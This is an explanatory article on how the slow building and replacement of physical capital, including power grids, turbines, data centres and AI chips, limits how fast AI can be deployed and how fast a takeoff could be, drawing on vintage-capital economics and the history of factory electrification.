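# How physical capital turnover limits the speed of AI deployment and takeoff

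## Capital, lead times and takeoff defined

Physical capital is the durable equipment and structures that people use to produce goods and services, such as power stations, factories, vehicles, computer chips and buildings. Capital turnover is the gradual replacement of old capital with new. Both matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI software takes hours to copy, while the machines it runs on, or might one day operate, take months or years to make.

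On 3 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". The same day, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that US power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. The World Economic Forum (2026) says that data centres, the buildings full of chips where AI models run, take two to three years to plan and build, and that the wait for a grid connection is four to ten years in many regions.

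The comparison makes software deployment look somewhat faster than it is. Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at a site in Texas that had to be built first. The "days" cover only the time it takes to get a finished model to users on existing machines. Most disputes about capital turnover and AI are about how far AI can go on existing machines and how much of its effect has to wait for construction.

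### Stocks, service lives and lead times

The capital stock is all the equipment, structures and infrastructure in use at a given time. Statisticians measure it in money, since there is no other obvious way to add a turbine to a warehouse. Investment adds to it. Depreciation, the value that the stock loses each year through wear, ageing, accident and obsolescence, takes away from it. Chester and Jarvis, in *Heterogeneous capital stocks and economic inertia in the US economy*, write the relation as

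$$\frac{dK}{dt} = u - D = u - dK$$

where K is the value of the stock, u is investment per year, D is depreciation per year and d (on the right-hand side) is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock lost each year. In words, the change in the stock equals investment minus depreciation. Dividing the stock by its yearly depreciation gives the turnover time, T = K/D = 1/d, in years.

Suppose a country has machines worth $1,000 billion that depreciate at 5% a year, a rate several climate-economy models use for whole economies. The turnover time is 20 years. The stock loses $50 billion in the first year, so investing $50 billion would keep it at $1,000 billion, and investing $80 billion would raise it to $1,030 billion. Now suppose that from some date on, every machine the country buys is of a new kind that AI can operate.

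| Investment per year | Old machines left after 8 years | New machines after 8 years | Year in which new overtakes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 663 | 337 | 14th |
| 100 | 663 | 673 | 8th |
| 500 | 663 | 3,366 | 2nd |

The old machines disappear at the same pace in every row. Slow retirement slows the changeover only when investment stays close to the replacement level. Whether the country could buy ten times as many machines depends on the factories that make them.

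Service life is how long an asset stays in use before its owner retires it, and it can differ from the turnover time. Suppose a firm buys one machine a year for 100, keeps each for ten years and writes off the cost in equal yearly amounts. It owns ten machines, on average half written off, so its stock is worth 500. Dividing that by its yearly depreciation of 100 gives a turnover time of five years, although each machine is used for ten. Chester and Jarvis estimated turnover times for 3,015 classes of US assets from accounts covering 1947 to 2018. Their estimates broadly agreed with published service lives, but some differed widely, particularly for assets that last more than 20 years. Service lives can also change, because an owner can scrap a working machine early and forgo the remaining returns. Economists use vintage models, which sort capital by the year it was installed, to work out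 when doing so is profitable.

Lead time is the total wait from a decision to working capacity. It consists of the order queue, which is the wait before a supplier or grid operator starts work on the order, and the build time, which runs from the start of construction or manufacture until the capacity works. Published figures often combine the two. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre that tracks requests to join the grid, reported in *Queued Up* (2025) that the typical power project built in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. These figures include time in the queue, so the increase doesn't mean that power stations take two and a half times as long to build. According to the American Public Power Association's account of the laboratory's newer data, the median project in 2025 took well over three years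 from its request to a signed connection agreement, and more than five to reach operation. That leaves roughly two years for construction, though this estimate is crude because it subtracts one median from another and the figure for operation covers only some regions. More workers or robots might shorten construction, but they would do little to shorten the wait for a connection agreement.

Compute is computing capacity for training and running AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI development, counts specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them as compute. This is sensible because the chips can't work without power.

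Forecasts of compute usually come as doubling times. A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate g doubles every ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, sets the growth of installed compute at ln 2/6 per month, so the total doubles every six months and grows eightfold in eighteen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a historical doubling time of six months since the early 2010s, but for the compute used to *train* models. Training compute can grow faster than the installed stock for a while by taking a larger share of it, so a six-month doubling in training does not prove that chip factories and power stations have kept the same pace.

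### Three limits that people confuse

"Capital is slow" can mean that old equipment lasts a long time, that new equipment takes long to build, or that industry can make only a limited amount of it each year.

The retirement rate determines how long old equipment remains part of the capital stock. It matters when new machines have to replace old ones. A haulage firm needs only a certain number of lorries, and will not buy a driverless one while its current lorry is still worth running. The retirement rate matters much less when new equipment adds to the stock. A data centre can open without another closing, and robots can work in a new factory while the old one keeps running. Power stations last for decades, but this does not mean that an AI-driven economy must be decades away, because new equipment can be added without retiring the old.

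Build time is how long it takes after a decision for the first new capacity to start work. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, as *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Electricity 2026* (2026) that new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, against one to three years for a data centre. A long build time does not by itself limit how much can be built. If a country starts ten power stations at once and each takes three years, it will have all ten after three years.

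The yearly output of existing industry limits how much new capacity can arrive per year, because starting ten projects at once requires ten sets of equipment. Gas turbines are the clearest current case. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and manufacturers have sold their advanced models years ahead. One reason is that only a few foundries can produce the special alloys and coatings, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*.

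Suppose, for illustration, that turbine makers can finish 100 machines a year and already work at capacity, and orders rise from 100 a year to 170. After two years there are 140 unfilled orders, and a new customer waits 1.4 years for work to start. Lead times can therefore lengthen sharply in a boom even though each turbine takes as long to build as before. Paying more mostly changes a buyer's place in the queue until someone builds another foundry, which has its own lead time.

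In practice, several kinds of limits apply at once. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks to new data centres: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). Permission and construction largely limit grid connections and transmission lines, while factory output largely limits the other four. None of the six depends much on how long old equipment lasts.

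Even people who expect very fast growth disagree about how much the output limit matters for AI. In the discussion under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, its author argues that an economy can make up for long lead times in chipmaking by expanding the sector, which is a small part of the capital the economy needs. A commenter replies that this depends on whether any amount of spending can rapidly expand such a complex industry. Both could be right, because the author had in mind an economy already arranged for growth, while the commenter was thinking of the industry as it exists now.

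### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in output

"Takeoff" has two meanings in writing about AI. It is either the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which its economic effects become very large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, gives a well-known definition of each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months to years and "slow" if it takes decades or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Two people can therefore agree on when everything will happen and still disagree about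 whether the takeoff is slow. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas physical output now doubles only every few decades, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

A takeoff in capability could happen inside a few laboratories, with little change outside them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even that estimate may depend on new construction. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same 18 months, and in its model compute grows eightfold over the period. The dependence on compute is fairly weak, since quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress in the model. But if compute is frozen at its starting level, the model's equations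 give about 32 months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats hardware as a stricter constraint, one that limits which abilities can run at all. For illustration, the paper supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI and that physical capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year. If capacity were just enough for human-level AI and the requirement did not fall, the hundredfold increase would take about 18 years. If compute doubled every six months, it would take a little over three years. The range is more informative than either number, because nobody knows the true requirement and better algorithms could lower it.

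A takeoff in output depends on how quickly people put AI to use, as well as on how capable the software is. Software can be deployed faster than machines because new copies can run on computers that already exist. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's announcement of Astra, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), offered the model through Amazon's cloud as well as OpenAI's own service, so firms already renting computers from Amazon had nothing to install. Some delay is deliberate, as when OpenAI held Astra back to add safety tests. Every copy in use still takes up compute, and compute that serves customers is not available for research. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027.

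Every robot deployed needs its own motors, gears and battery, all of which have to be manufactured, even though its software may take only an hour to copy. The usual precedent is electrification, where productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software can spread through the cloud almost at once. Their argument is fair for chatbots but much weaker for lorries and chemical plants.

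Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds an economic reason to expect output to lag. Production is a chain of tasks, and growth speeds up only when AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. But the same weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since damage to one can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system without any new factories being built.

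The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI able to do AI research can improve itself on the chips already installed, and that an economy in which AI and robots do every job could then double its output about once a year. Physical capital may slow takeoff because more AI needs more chips and power, more output needs more factories and machines, and the supply of all of these is limited at first by what today's industry can make.

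Evidence on whether AI research can speed up without more chips is limited. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers' work can substitute for compute. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but became complements when they accounted for the growing scale of frontier experiments, which means a shortage of compute would hold research back however many AI researchers there were.

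The yearly doubling of output is based on a calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* of the economy's self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest it could grow if it reinvested everything it makes. The calculation assumes full automation and an economy already weighted towards heavy industry and machinery. The author expects the shift from the present US economy to take several years.

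## How new technology spreads through long-lived equipment

The speed of such a shift depends partly on how quickly new kinds of machines replace old ones. Economists have studied this since the late 1950s with vintage models, which assume that each machine keeps the technology of the year it was installed until its owner retires it.

Earlier growth models assumed that an invention makes every machine more productive at once, including those already installed. The economist Robert Solow had built the best known of these models, but by 1960 he was unhappy with it. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) quotes his complaint that it treated technical progress as "something like time-and-motion study", meaning a better way of organising work that needs no new equipment.

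### From putty to clay

Solow's 1960 model adds one factor, q, to the relation between investment and the capital stock. As Greenwood and Jovanovic write it,

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = q\,i - \delta k$$

where k is effective capital, i is investment, δ is the yearly rate of wear, and q is the amount of effective capital that a unit of investment buys. Technical progress raises q. If q doubles, existing machines work exactly as before, but the same money now buys equipment that is twice as productive. If nobody invests, progress has no effect on output.

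Johansen (1959), in *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth*, proposed that firms can choose their technique only until they install the equipment. A company planning a textile mill can buy many simple looms and hire many weavers, or buy a few automatic looms and hire few weavers. Once the looms are in place, each needs the same number of workers for the rest of its life. Economists call this assumption "putty-clay", because capital is soft while a firm is planning and hard afterwards. Johansen offered it as a compromise between models in which labour and capital always combine in fixed proportions and models in which firms can swap one for the other at any time. He thought it particularly suitable for studying how new techniques come into use.

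*Neoclassical Growth with Fixed Factor Proportions* (Solow, Tobin and colleagues, 1971; first published 1966) assumes that each machine has a fixed capacity and needs a fixed number of workers, with no choice about either even before installation. The latest model has at least as much capacity as any older model that costs the same to make, and needs no more workers. All investment therefore goes into the latest model, so investing more mainly modernises the stock.

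In all of these models, new factories adopt a better production method before existing ones do. Its effect on the whole economy depends on how much of the capital stock is new.

### The share of new equipment

Let a new technology arrive in year 0, and let every buyer choose it from then on. Owners retire a constant share d of the stock each year, whatever its age, and the total stock grows at a continuous rate g. If the stock was K₀ at the start, then after t years K₀e^(−dt) of the old equipment is left, while the total has grown to K₀e^(gt). Dividing one by the other gives an old share of e^(−(d+g)t), so the new share is

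$$1 - e^{-(d+g)t}$$

New equipment makes up half the stock after ln 2/(d+g) years, or about 0.69/(d+g).

| Retirement rate d | Growth rate g | Years until half is new | Years until 90% is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 13.9 | 46.1 |
| 5% | 2% | 9.9 | 32.9 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.8 | 9.2 |

How fast the stock renews depends only on the sum of the retirement rate d and the growth rate g. An extra percentage point of either has the same effect, though only growth makes the stock larger. The economy has to install (d+g)K of new equipment each year, and d+g can't exceed the rate at which the stock can reproduce itself. If the stock is worth three years of output and 5% is retired each year, growth of 2% takes 21% of output, and growth of 20% takes 75%.

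The formula makes two assumptions that can fail. One is that a machine's chance of retirement doesn't depend on its age. If every machine instead lasted exactly 20 years and the stock did not grow, half of it would be new after ten years and all of it after twenty. With the constant 5% rate, 37% of the old machines are still there after twenty years. (Actual service lives lie somewhere between these patterns and vary a great deal by type of asset.)

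The other assumption is that everyone buys the new technology as soon as it exists. If only a fraction s of investment goes into it, its share of the stock is s(1 − e^(−(d+g)t)), which never exceeds s. If a third of investment keeps going to the old design, the new one levels off at two thirds of the stock, however fast the stock turns over.

### When an old plant is worth keeping

Owners decide when to retire equipment by comparing costs, not at a fixed rate. An owner keeps an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. The old machine's purchase price and any debt still owed on it don't affect the decision, because replacing the machine wouldn't change either. If the owner could sell the old machine or its site, the income given up by keeping it counts as part of the running cost.

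A factory that makes a million parts a year might cost $8 million a year to run, including $5 million in wages, and could operate for another 15 years. A new AI-run factory with the same output would cost $40 million to build and $5 million a year to run, including $1 million in wages, and would last 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, the owner would have to recover about $3.2 million a year to pay for building it.

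| Case ($ million a year) | New: purchase | New: running | New: full cost | Old: running | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI-run factory | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | Keep old |
| Wages rise by 10% | 3.2 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 8.5 | Scrap old |
| New factory costs half as much and runs for $4 million | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | Scrap old |

In the first case, the owner keeps the old factory even though the new one would cost $3 million a year less to run. In the last, the owner scraps a working factory 15 years early, which saves $2.4 million a year. New technology can therefore replace working equipment early, but only if the improvement is large enough.

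Higher wages are the classic reason machines become obsolete in putty-clay models, because an old machine can't use less labour when labour becomes expensive. Jovanovic and Yatsenko (2010), in *Investment in vintage capital*, describe an early model by David Cass and Joseph Stiglitz in which wages rise as capital accumulates, until the old labour-intensive machines are no longer worth running. *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation* applies the same logic to individual machines: how much each one is used depends on what it earns above its running costs.

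Owners can delay the switch if they expect new factories to get cheaper. If prices fall 10% a year, an owner who buys now for $40 million pays $4 million more than one who waits a year, plus $2 million in interest. With the higher wages, buying now would save only $3.4 million in running costs, so waiting is better. In the last case of the table, buying now saves $4 million and costs $3 million, so buying now is better. Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, cite the historian Nathan Rosenberg's argument that people put off adopting new technology for this reason. Rapid progress in robots could slow their sales for a while, but only if buyers are able to wait.

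The rule also assumes that the owner can get a new machine without a long wait. A firm whose supplier is booked up for four years will keep running its old machine in the meantime, even if the new one would be far cheaper.

### Retrofit

Retrofit, which means fitting new technology to old equipment, is a third way around slow retirement, after fast growth and early scrapping. In the factory example, suppose a new control system costs $8 million, lasts ten years and cuts the old factory's running cost from $8 million to $6 million a year. Paying for the system adds about $1 million a year, bringing the total to about $7 million. That is less than the annual cost of leaving the old factory alone ($8 million) or of the first AI-run factory ($8.2 million).

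If owners convert a share r of the old equipment each year, r is added to d and g in the formula, and the new share becomes 1 − e^(−(d+g+r)t). With retirement at 5%, growth at 2% and conversion at 10%, half the stock uses the new technology after about four years, compared with ten years without conversion. However, a converted plant is only partly new, and it's harder to displace. After converting, the owner in the example would replace the plant only if the full cost of a new factory fell below $6 million.

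Early vintage models left retrofit out, since all investment in them goes into the latest equipment. Jovanovic and Yatsenko object that this conflicts with experience, because firms refurbish old buildings, repair old machines and retrain old workers while they buy new equipment. They model the stock of each vintage v as

$$\frac{\partial k_v}{\partial t} = -\delta k_v + u_v$$

where u_v is the money that firms keep putting into that vintage after its first year. Firms do so because old and new equipment work together and because they are still learning to use each vintage. In the case the authors think realistic, investment in a vintage continues even after its stock has peaked, then stops, and the equipment wears out.

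Robots that can do a worker's job at an existing machine would be an unusual kind of retrofit. Under Johansen's assumption, the amount of labour the machine needs is fixed, but robots could supply it. If robots cut the wage bill by 60% in both factories of the example, the old one would cost $5 million a year to run, while the full cost of the new one would be $7.6 million. Cheap robot labour would spread quickly through old factories and help to keep them open. This applies only to robots that can handle equipment designed for people.

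### Long-run growth and the transition

In *The New View of Investment*, the economist Edmund Phelps (1962) asked whether it matters for growth that progress has to arrive through new equipment. He treated the long run and the short run separately, and his long-run answer became famous. *The importance of the embodied question revisited* (Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro, 1999) restates it. Some progress is disembodied, meaning that it improves all equipment at once, and some is embodied in new equipment. When each proceeds at a constant rate, the economy's long-run growth depends on the sum of the two rates, with embodied progress weighted by capital's share of income, and not on how that sum is split between them.

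The reason is that in steady growth the age profile of the stock stays the same. The average machine is always the same number of years behind the best one, so both improve at the same rate. A simple version of the model makes the point. Let q be the efficiency of new machines and Q the average efficiency of the stock. Each year a share d+g of the stock is newly installed, so

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = (d+g)(q - Q)$$

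If the share of machines retired each year (d) plus the growth rate of the stock (g) is 7%, and new machines improve by 2% a year, the average machine in use settles at 78% as good as the best and also improves by 2% a year.

If progress in new machines jumps from 2% to 10% a year, Phelps's result implies that the stock will eventually improve by 10% a year too. But the result doesn't describe the transition, which is what matters most for takeoff. On the day of the jump, the stock is still improving by 2% a year. That rate rises to 5.3% after five years, 7.6% after ten and 9.5% after twenty. If the stock had been growing by 20% a year, so that d+g was 25%, the rate after five years would have been 8.3%.

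Phelps found that embodied progress speeds up the economy's approach to its long-run path. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow drew the policy lesson that investing more moves new technology into production faster, which raises a country's growth for some years but leaves its steady-state rate unchanged.

Even the long-run result depends on assuming that progress comes from outside the economy. In the model of Boucekkine and colleagues, progress instead comes from experience gained through investment. When that progress is embodied in new equipment, existing equipment loses value faster, which makes capital more expensive to own and permanently lowers growth.

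### How much progress needs new equipment

Economists have disagreed for decades about how much technological progress is embodied in new capital. Solow expected his first model with embodiment to fit the US data better than the model without it. It didn't, and he called the result at least a puzzle. Edward Denison, the leading specialist in growth accounting, argued in 1964 that the question was "of little importance for policy in the United States", because making the capital stock a year younger on average would barely change output.

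Denison's argument holds when progress is slow. If new machines improve by 2% a year, a stock that is a year younger is only about 2% more efficient. If they improved by 20% a year, the gain would be about ten times as large, and the age of the stock would matter a good deal.

Research on vintage models collapsed in the late 1960s, partly because of this dispute and partly because the mathematics was hard, according to *Vintage Capital Growth Theory* (Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, 2015). It revived in the 1990s. *Vintage Capital* (2008), by the same three economists, links the growing support for Solow's view to Robert Gordon's 1990 work on the prices of durable goods.

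Falling equipment prices offer a way to measure embodied progress. In the postwar United States, the price of equipment fell about 4% a year relative to consumer goods, and Greenwood and Jovanovic take this as the rate at which equipment improved. In their calculation, 17% of income goes to equipment and 70% to labour, so better equipment adds 0.17/0.70 × 4%, or about one percentage point a year, to growth. They attribute 63% of output growth to progress embodied in equipment and 35% to progress that improves everything.

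US productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973, just as computers and robots were arriving, and correcting the capital stock for quality makes the slowdown look worse. Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute the slowdown to the time it takes to adopt new equipment and learn to use it. In their simulation, technical progress embodied in new equipment speeds up from 3.5% to 5% a year, and labour productivity at first stalls. Productivity takes about thirty years to overtake the path it would have followed without the new technology, or about twenty if users have nothing to learn.

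International evidence weakly supports embodiment, the idea that new technology takes effect through investment in new equipment. Edward Wolff compared seven large economies from 1880 to 1979 and found that technical progress was fastest in those that invested fastest. Solow liked the finding, but warned that countries good at using new technology might invest more because investment there is more profitable.

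The best evidence that productivity can also grow without new equipment comes from the Lawrence no. 2 cotton mill in the United States. The mill added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, according to a study by Paul David that Greenwood and Jovanovic cite. Its output per hour still grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the whole period. People can evidently get a lot more out of old machines just by learning to use them better.

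### Electric power in American factories

Electrification is the usual test of these models. The historians Paul David and Warren Devine argued that electricity spread slowly because factories had to be redesigned to make good use of it. In their account, as summarised by Atkeson and Kehoe, an older factory's single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

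Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the existing shafts, and then to drive small groups of machines. Both were partial changes, much like a retrofit. The full benefit came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, improve light and ventilation, and install overhead cranes where the shafts had been. Making these changes generally required a new factory. Paul David and Gavin Wright blamed the slow start on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", which is the scrapping rule in other words.

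Electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power in US manufacturing in 1899, 50% in 1919 and over 75% in 1929. The share of steam and water fell by about 3% a year in the first twenty years and by at least 7% a year in the next ten, which doesn't fit the simple share formula with a constant d+g. One likely reason is that many firms were still buying steam equipment early on, so s was well below one. David's finding that fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and fabricated metals, tended to adopt electricity first does fit the formula well, because these industries were building new plants anyway.

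Atkeson and Kehoe turned the historians' account into a model. In their model, each new plant uses the best design available when it opens, then becomes more productive as its managers learn. Every year the owner either keeps the plant open or closes it and starts again with the latest design, losing everything learned in the old one. To set the pace of learning, they used 1988 census data on how US plants open, grow and close. A typical group of plants employs a rising share of workers for about 20 years. They then assumed that designs began to improve faster in 1869, by enough to raise long-run growth in output per hour from 1.6% to 3.3% a year.

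In the model, plants with post-1869 designs take 45 years to produce half of output. Electricity took 50 years from 1869 to supply half of factory power. Going from 5% to 50% takes 19 years in the model and took 20 in reality. Between 1899 and 1929, output per hour grows 2.4% a year in the model, compared with an actual 2.6%. The model's growth rate reaches 3.3% only by 1940.

The model fits the data well, but partly because Atkeson and Kehoe chose the starting and final growth rates to match the data. Only the path between them tests the model. They also concede that 1869 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. Engineers were still developing generators, motors and distribution until about 1899, so the 20 years from 5% to 50% are a better guide to how fast a finished technology spread.

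In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, the durability of machines plays no part in the delay, because firms can move equipment freely between plants every year. Closing a plant destroys only know-how. Owners hesitate to close old plants because slow progress before 1869 gave them a long time to perfect their old methods, and the first new designs are only slightly better. When Atkeson and Kehoe removed the extra know-how, new designs reached half of output in 27 years instead of 45. When they let progress improve all plants at once, growth rose to 3.2% almost immediately.

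To explain why adoption started slowly, David and Wright emphasized that old plants were still serviceable, while Atkeson and Kehoe emphasized that existing expertise was still valuable. Either factor would produce a slow start, so the success of Atkeson and Kehoe's model doesn't show which mattered more. The difference matters for AI because systems that could transfer know-how from an old plant to a new one would remove most of the delay in that model, but the new plant would cost just as much to build.

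Atkeson and Kehoe doubted that electrification was a good quantitative guide to information technology. In their model, firms build up less know-how with any one technology when progress is already fast, so they switch to a new one more readily. When they tested this with an economy whose growth rises from 3.3% to 5%, new technologies reached half of output in 14 years.

Past technologies show a similar acceleration. Steam power took 60 to 70 years to reach half of US factory power. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that steam locomotives took 54 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use in the United States, while diesels took 12. Individual railway companies also switched to diesels gradually, taking a median of eight to ten years, according to figures cited by Jovanovic and Yatsenko.

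The 14-year figure is not a forecast, because Atkeson and Kehoe wrote that nobody knew how long firms take to learn information technology, how much existing know-how they would have to give up, or even what the technology is embodied in. They suspected that it might be embodied in the way a firm is organised, in which case the age of the firm's buildings and machines would be the wrong thing to measure.

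## How long existing equipment stays in use

Statisticians can estimate how long buildings and machines last, although age may not be all that matters. Chester and Jarvis estimated these lifespans for the entire US economy, using data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. The BEA publishes the value, investment and depreciation of each class of asset for every year since 1947. Some classes are as narrow as one kind of equipment in one industry, while others cover housing and durable household goods.

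Turnover time stayed nearly constant from 1947 to 2018 in almost all of the 3,015 classes, so Chester and Jarvis gave each class a single figure. Because similar machines aren't all retired at the same age, they spread each class's value over a range of years around that figure, then added up the results. The combined values fell into three groups. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

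| Group | Mean turnover time (years) | Share of capital | Share of yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7 | 30% | 77% |
| Medium | 51 | 57% | 21% |
| Slow | 104 | 13% | 2% |

Real estate makes up most of the slow group, which also includes sewers. Over the 72 years, computers and software became much more important and heavy-industry equipment less so, but the three groups kept roughly the same sizes and turnover times.

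The BEA estimates depreciation largely from assumed service lives, not by counting machines as owners scrap them, so these turnover times partly reproduce its assumptions. Their broad agreement with published service lives is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

### Why the average is both 45 and 16 years

Chester and Jarvis get 44.7 years when they average the turnover times, weighting each dollar of capital equally, and 16.1 years when they divide total capital by total depreciation.

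Dividing capital by depreciation gives short-lived assets much more influence. Based on the table, $100 of capital includes $30 of fast assets that lose about $4.20 a year, $57 of medium assets that lose $1.10 and $13 of slow assets that lose 13 cents. Together they lose about $5.40 a year, so the ratio is 18 years. Variation within the groups lowers it further. The gap would exist even in an economy that had stopped growing, although Chester and Jarvis attribute it to growth, which they say amplifies the effect of short-lived assets.

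The 16-year figure is the right one for calculating how much a country must invest to keep its capital stock constant, which is about 6% of the stock's value each year. The 45-year figure is better for estimating how long a typical dollar's worth of existing capital will last. Neither describes a changeover well, because assets that depreciate quickly disappear early and the others remain for decades. The next table shows how much of today's capital would be left if each group shrank at its own constant rate.

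| Years from now | Three groups | Single 16.1-year average | Single 44.7-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 54% | 80% |
| 30 | 42% | 16% | 51% |
| 50 | 29% | 4% | 33% |

Chester and Jarvis simulated the same thing in more detail by cutting off all new investment. The stock shrank somewhat faster than in the table, but they also needed three separate rates to describe the decline. A forecast that applies one depreciation rate to the whole economy will therefore be badly wrong at some point. If it uses the 16-year average, it will show old capital disappearing much too soon.

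### Chips, buildings and power lines

The equipment AI depends on ranges from the fast group to the slow one. Amazon's 2025 accounts, as reproduced by edgar.tools, give the lives the company assumes for its own property. Advisor Perspectives' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an investment analysis, cites BEA figures for industrial structures. The other ranges in the table come from earlier research reviewed by Chester and Jarvis.

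| Asset | Service life (years) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment | 5–6 | Amazon's accounts |
| Heavy equipment | 10–13 | Amazon's accounts |
| Machinery and equipment in general | 20–30 | Jaccard and Rivers |
| Buildings | up to 40 | Amazon's accounts |
| Industrial structures | 40–45 | BEA |
| Power plants | 20–60 | Davis and Socolow |
| Power networks | 40 to over 75 | Shalizi and Lecocq, for the World Bank |

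Chip-making tools fall under machinery, and transformers and transmission lines fall under power networks, but lifetime figures for such broad categories could be far off for any one of these kinds of equipment. The range for power plants is also very wide. Davis and Socolow used that range to show how much the future emissions of existing plants depend on how long owners run them.

The parts of a data centre have different service lives. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of the technical infrastructure of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and data-centre land, buildings and related assets make up the rest, according to the company's filing on edgar.tools (2026). When Alphabet retires a server, most of the other 40% stays in place, so the replacement doesn't need a new building.

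### The dispute over AI chips

Investors have argued since late 2025 about whether five to six years is too long a depreciation period for AI chips. The period chosen has a large effect on reported profits. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, calculates that a company with $1 billion of servers records $333 million a year in depreciation if it expects them to last three years, but $167 million if it expects six. Alphabet generally assumes six years, as does CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Microsoft assumes two to six. None of these companies reports a separate life for AI chips, which they include with other servers.

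Companies have also changed their estimates of equipment's useful life in opposite directions. In January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five. It attributed the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In the same month, Meta (2025) raised the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

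The investor Michael Burry accuses the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) is skeptical of this claim. An accounting life is how long a particular company plans to use an asset, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. Mistakes also come to light eventually, because a company that retires equipment early has to report the loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in such charges.

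Neither side's case shows how long the chips will keep working. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that if an old chip still works, that doesn't prove the accounts are right or that the chip was a good investment. A chip can stop working, stop earning enough to justify its purchase price, or leave service, and these events can happen years apart.

**Physical failure** appears to be rare. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that a US research cluster replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. (Both are made by Nvidia, the largest AI chip company. The A100 dates from 2020, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.) Because only two H100s were replaced, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on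 interruptions to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, many of which needed only a restart.

The three-year estimates measure how long equipment stays profitable. Advisor Perspectives argues that an H100 earns a good return for three years, but that in the fourth its rent no longer covers its full cost, including the return its owner could have earned elsewhere. The owner keeps running it anyway, because the rent still exceeds the running cost.

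The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the rental price. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and costs $0.40 an hour to run. If customers use it 70% of the time, it has to rent for about $1.90 an hour to earn the owner a 10% yearly return over six years. At a price between $0.40 and $1.90, the owner earns less than that but is still better off running the chip than shutting it down.

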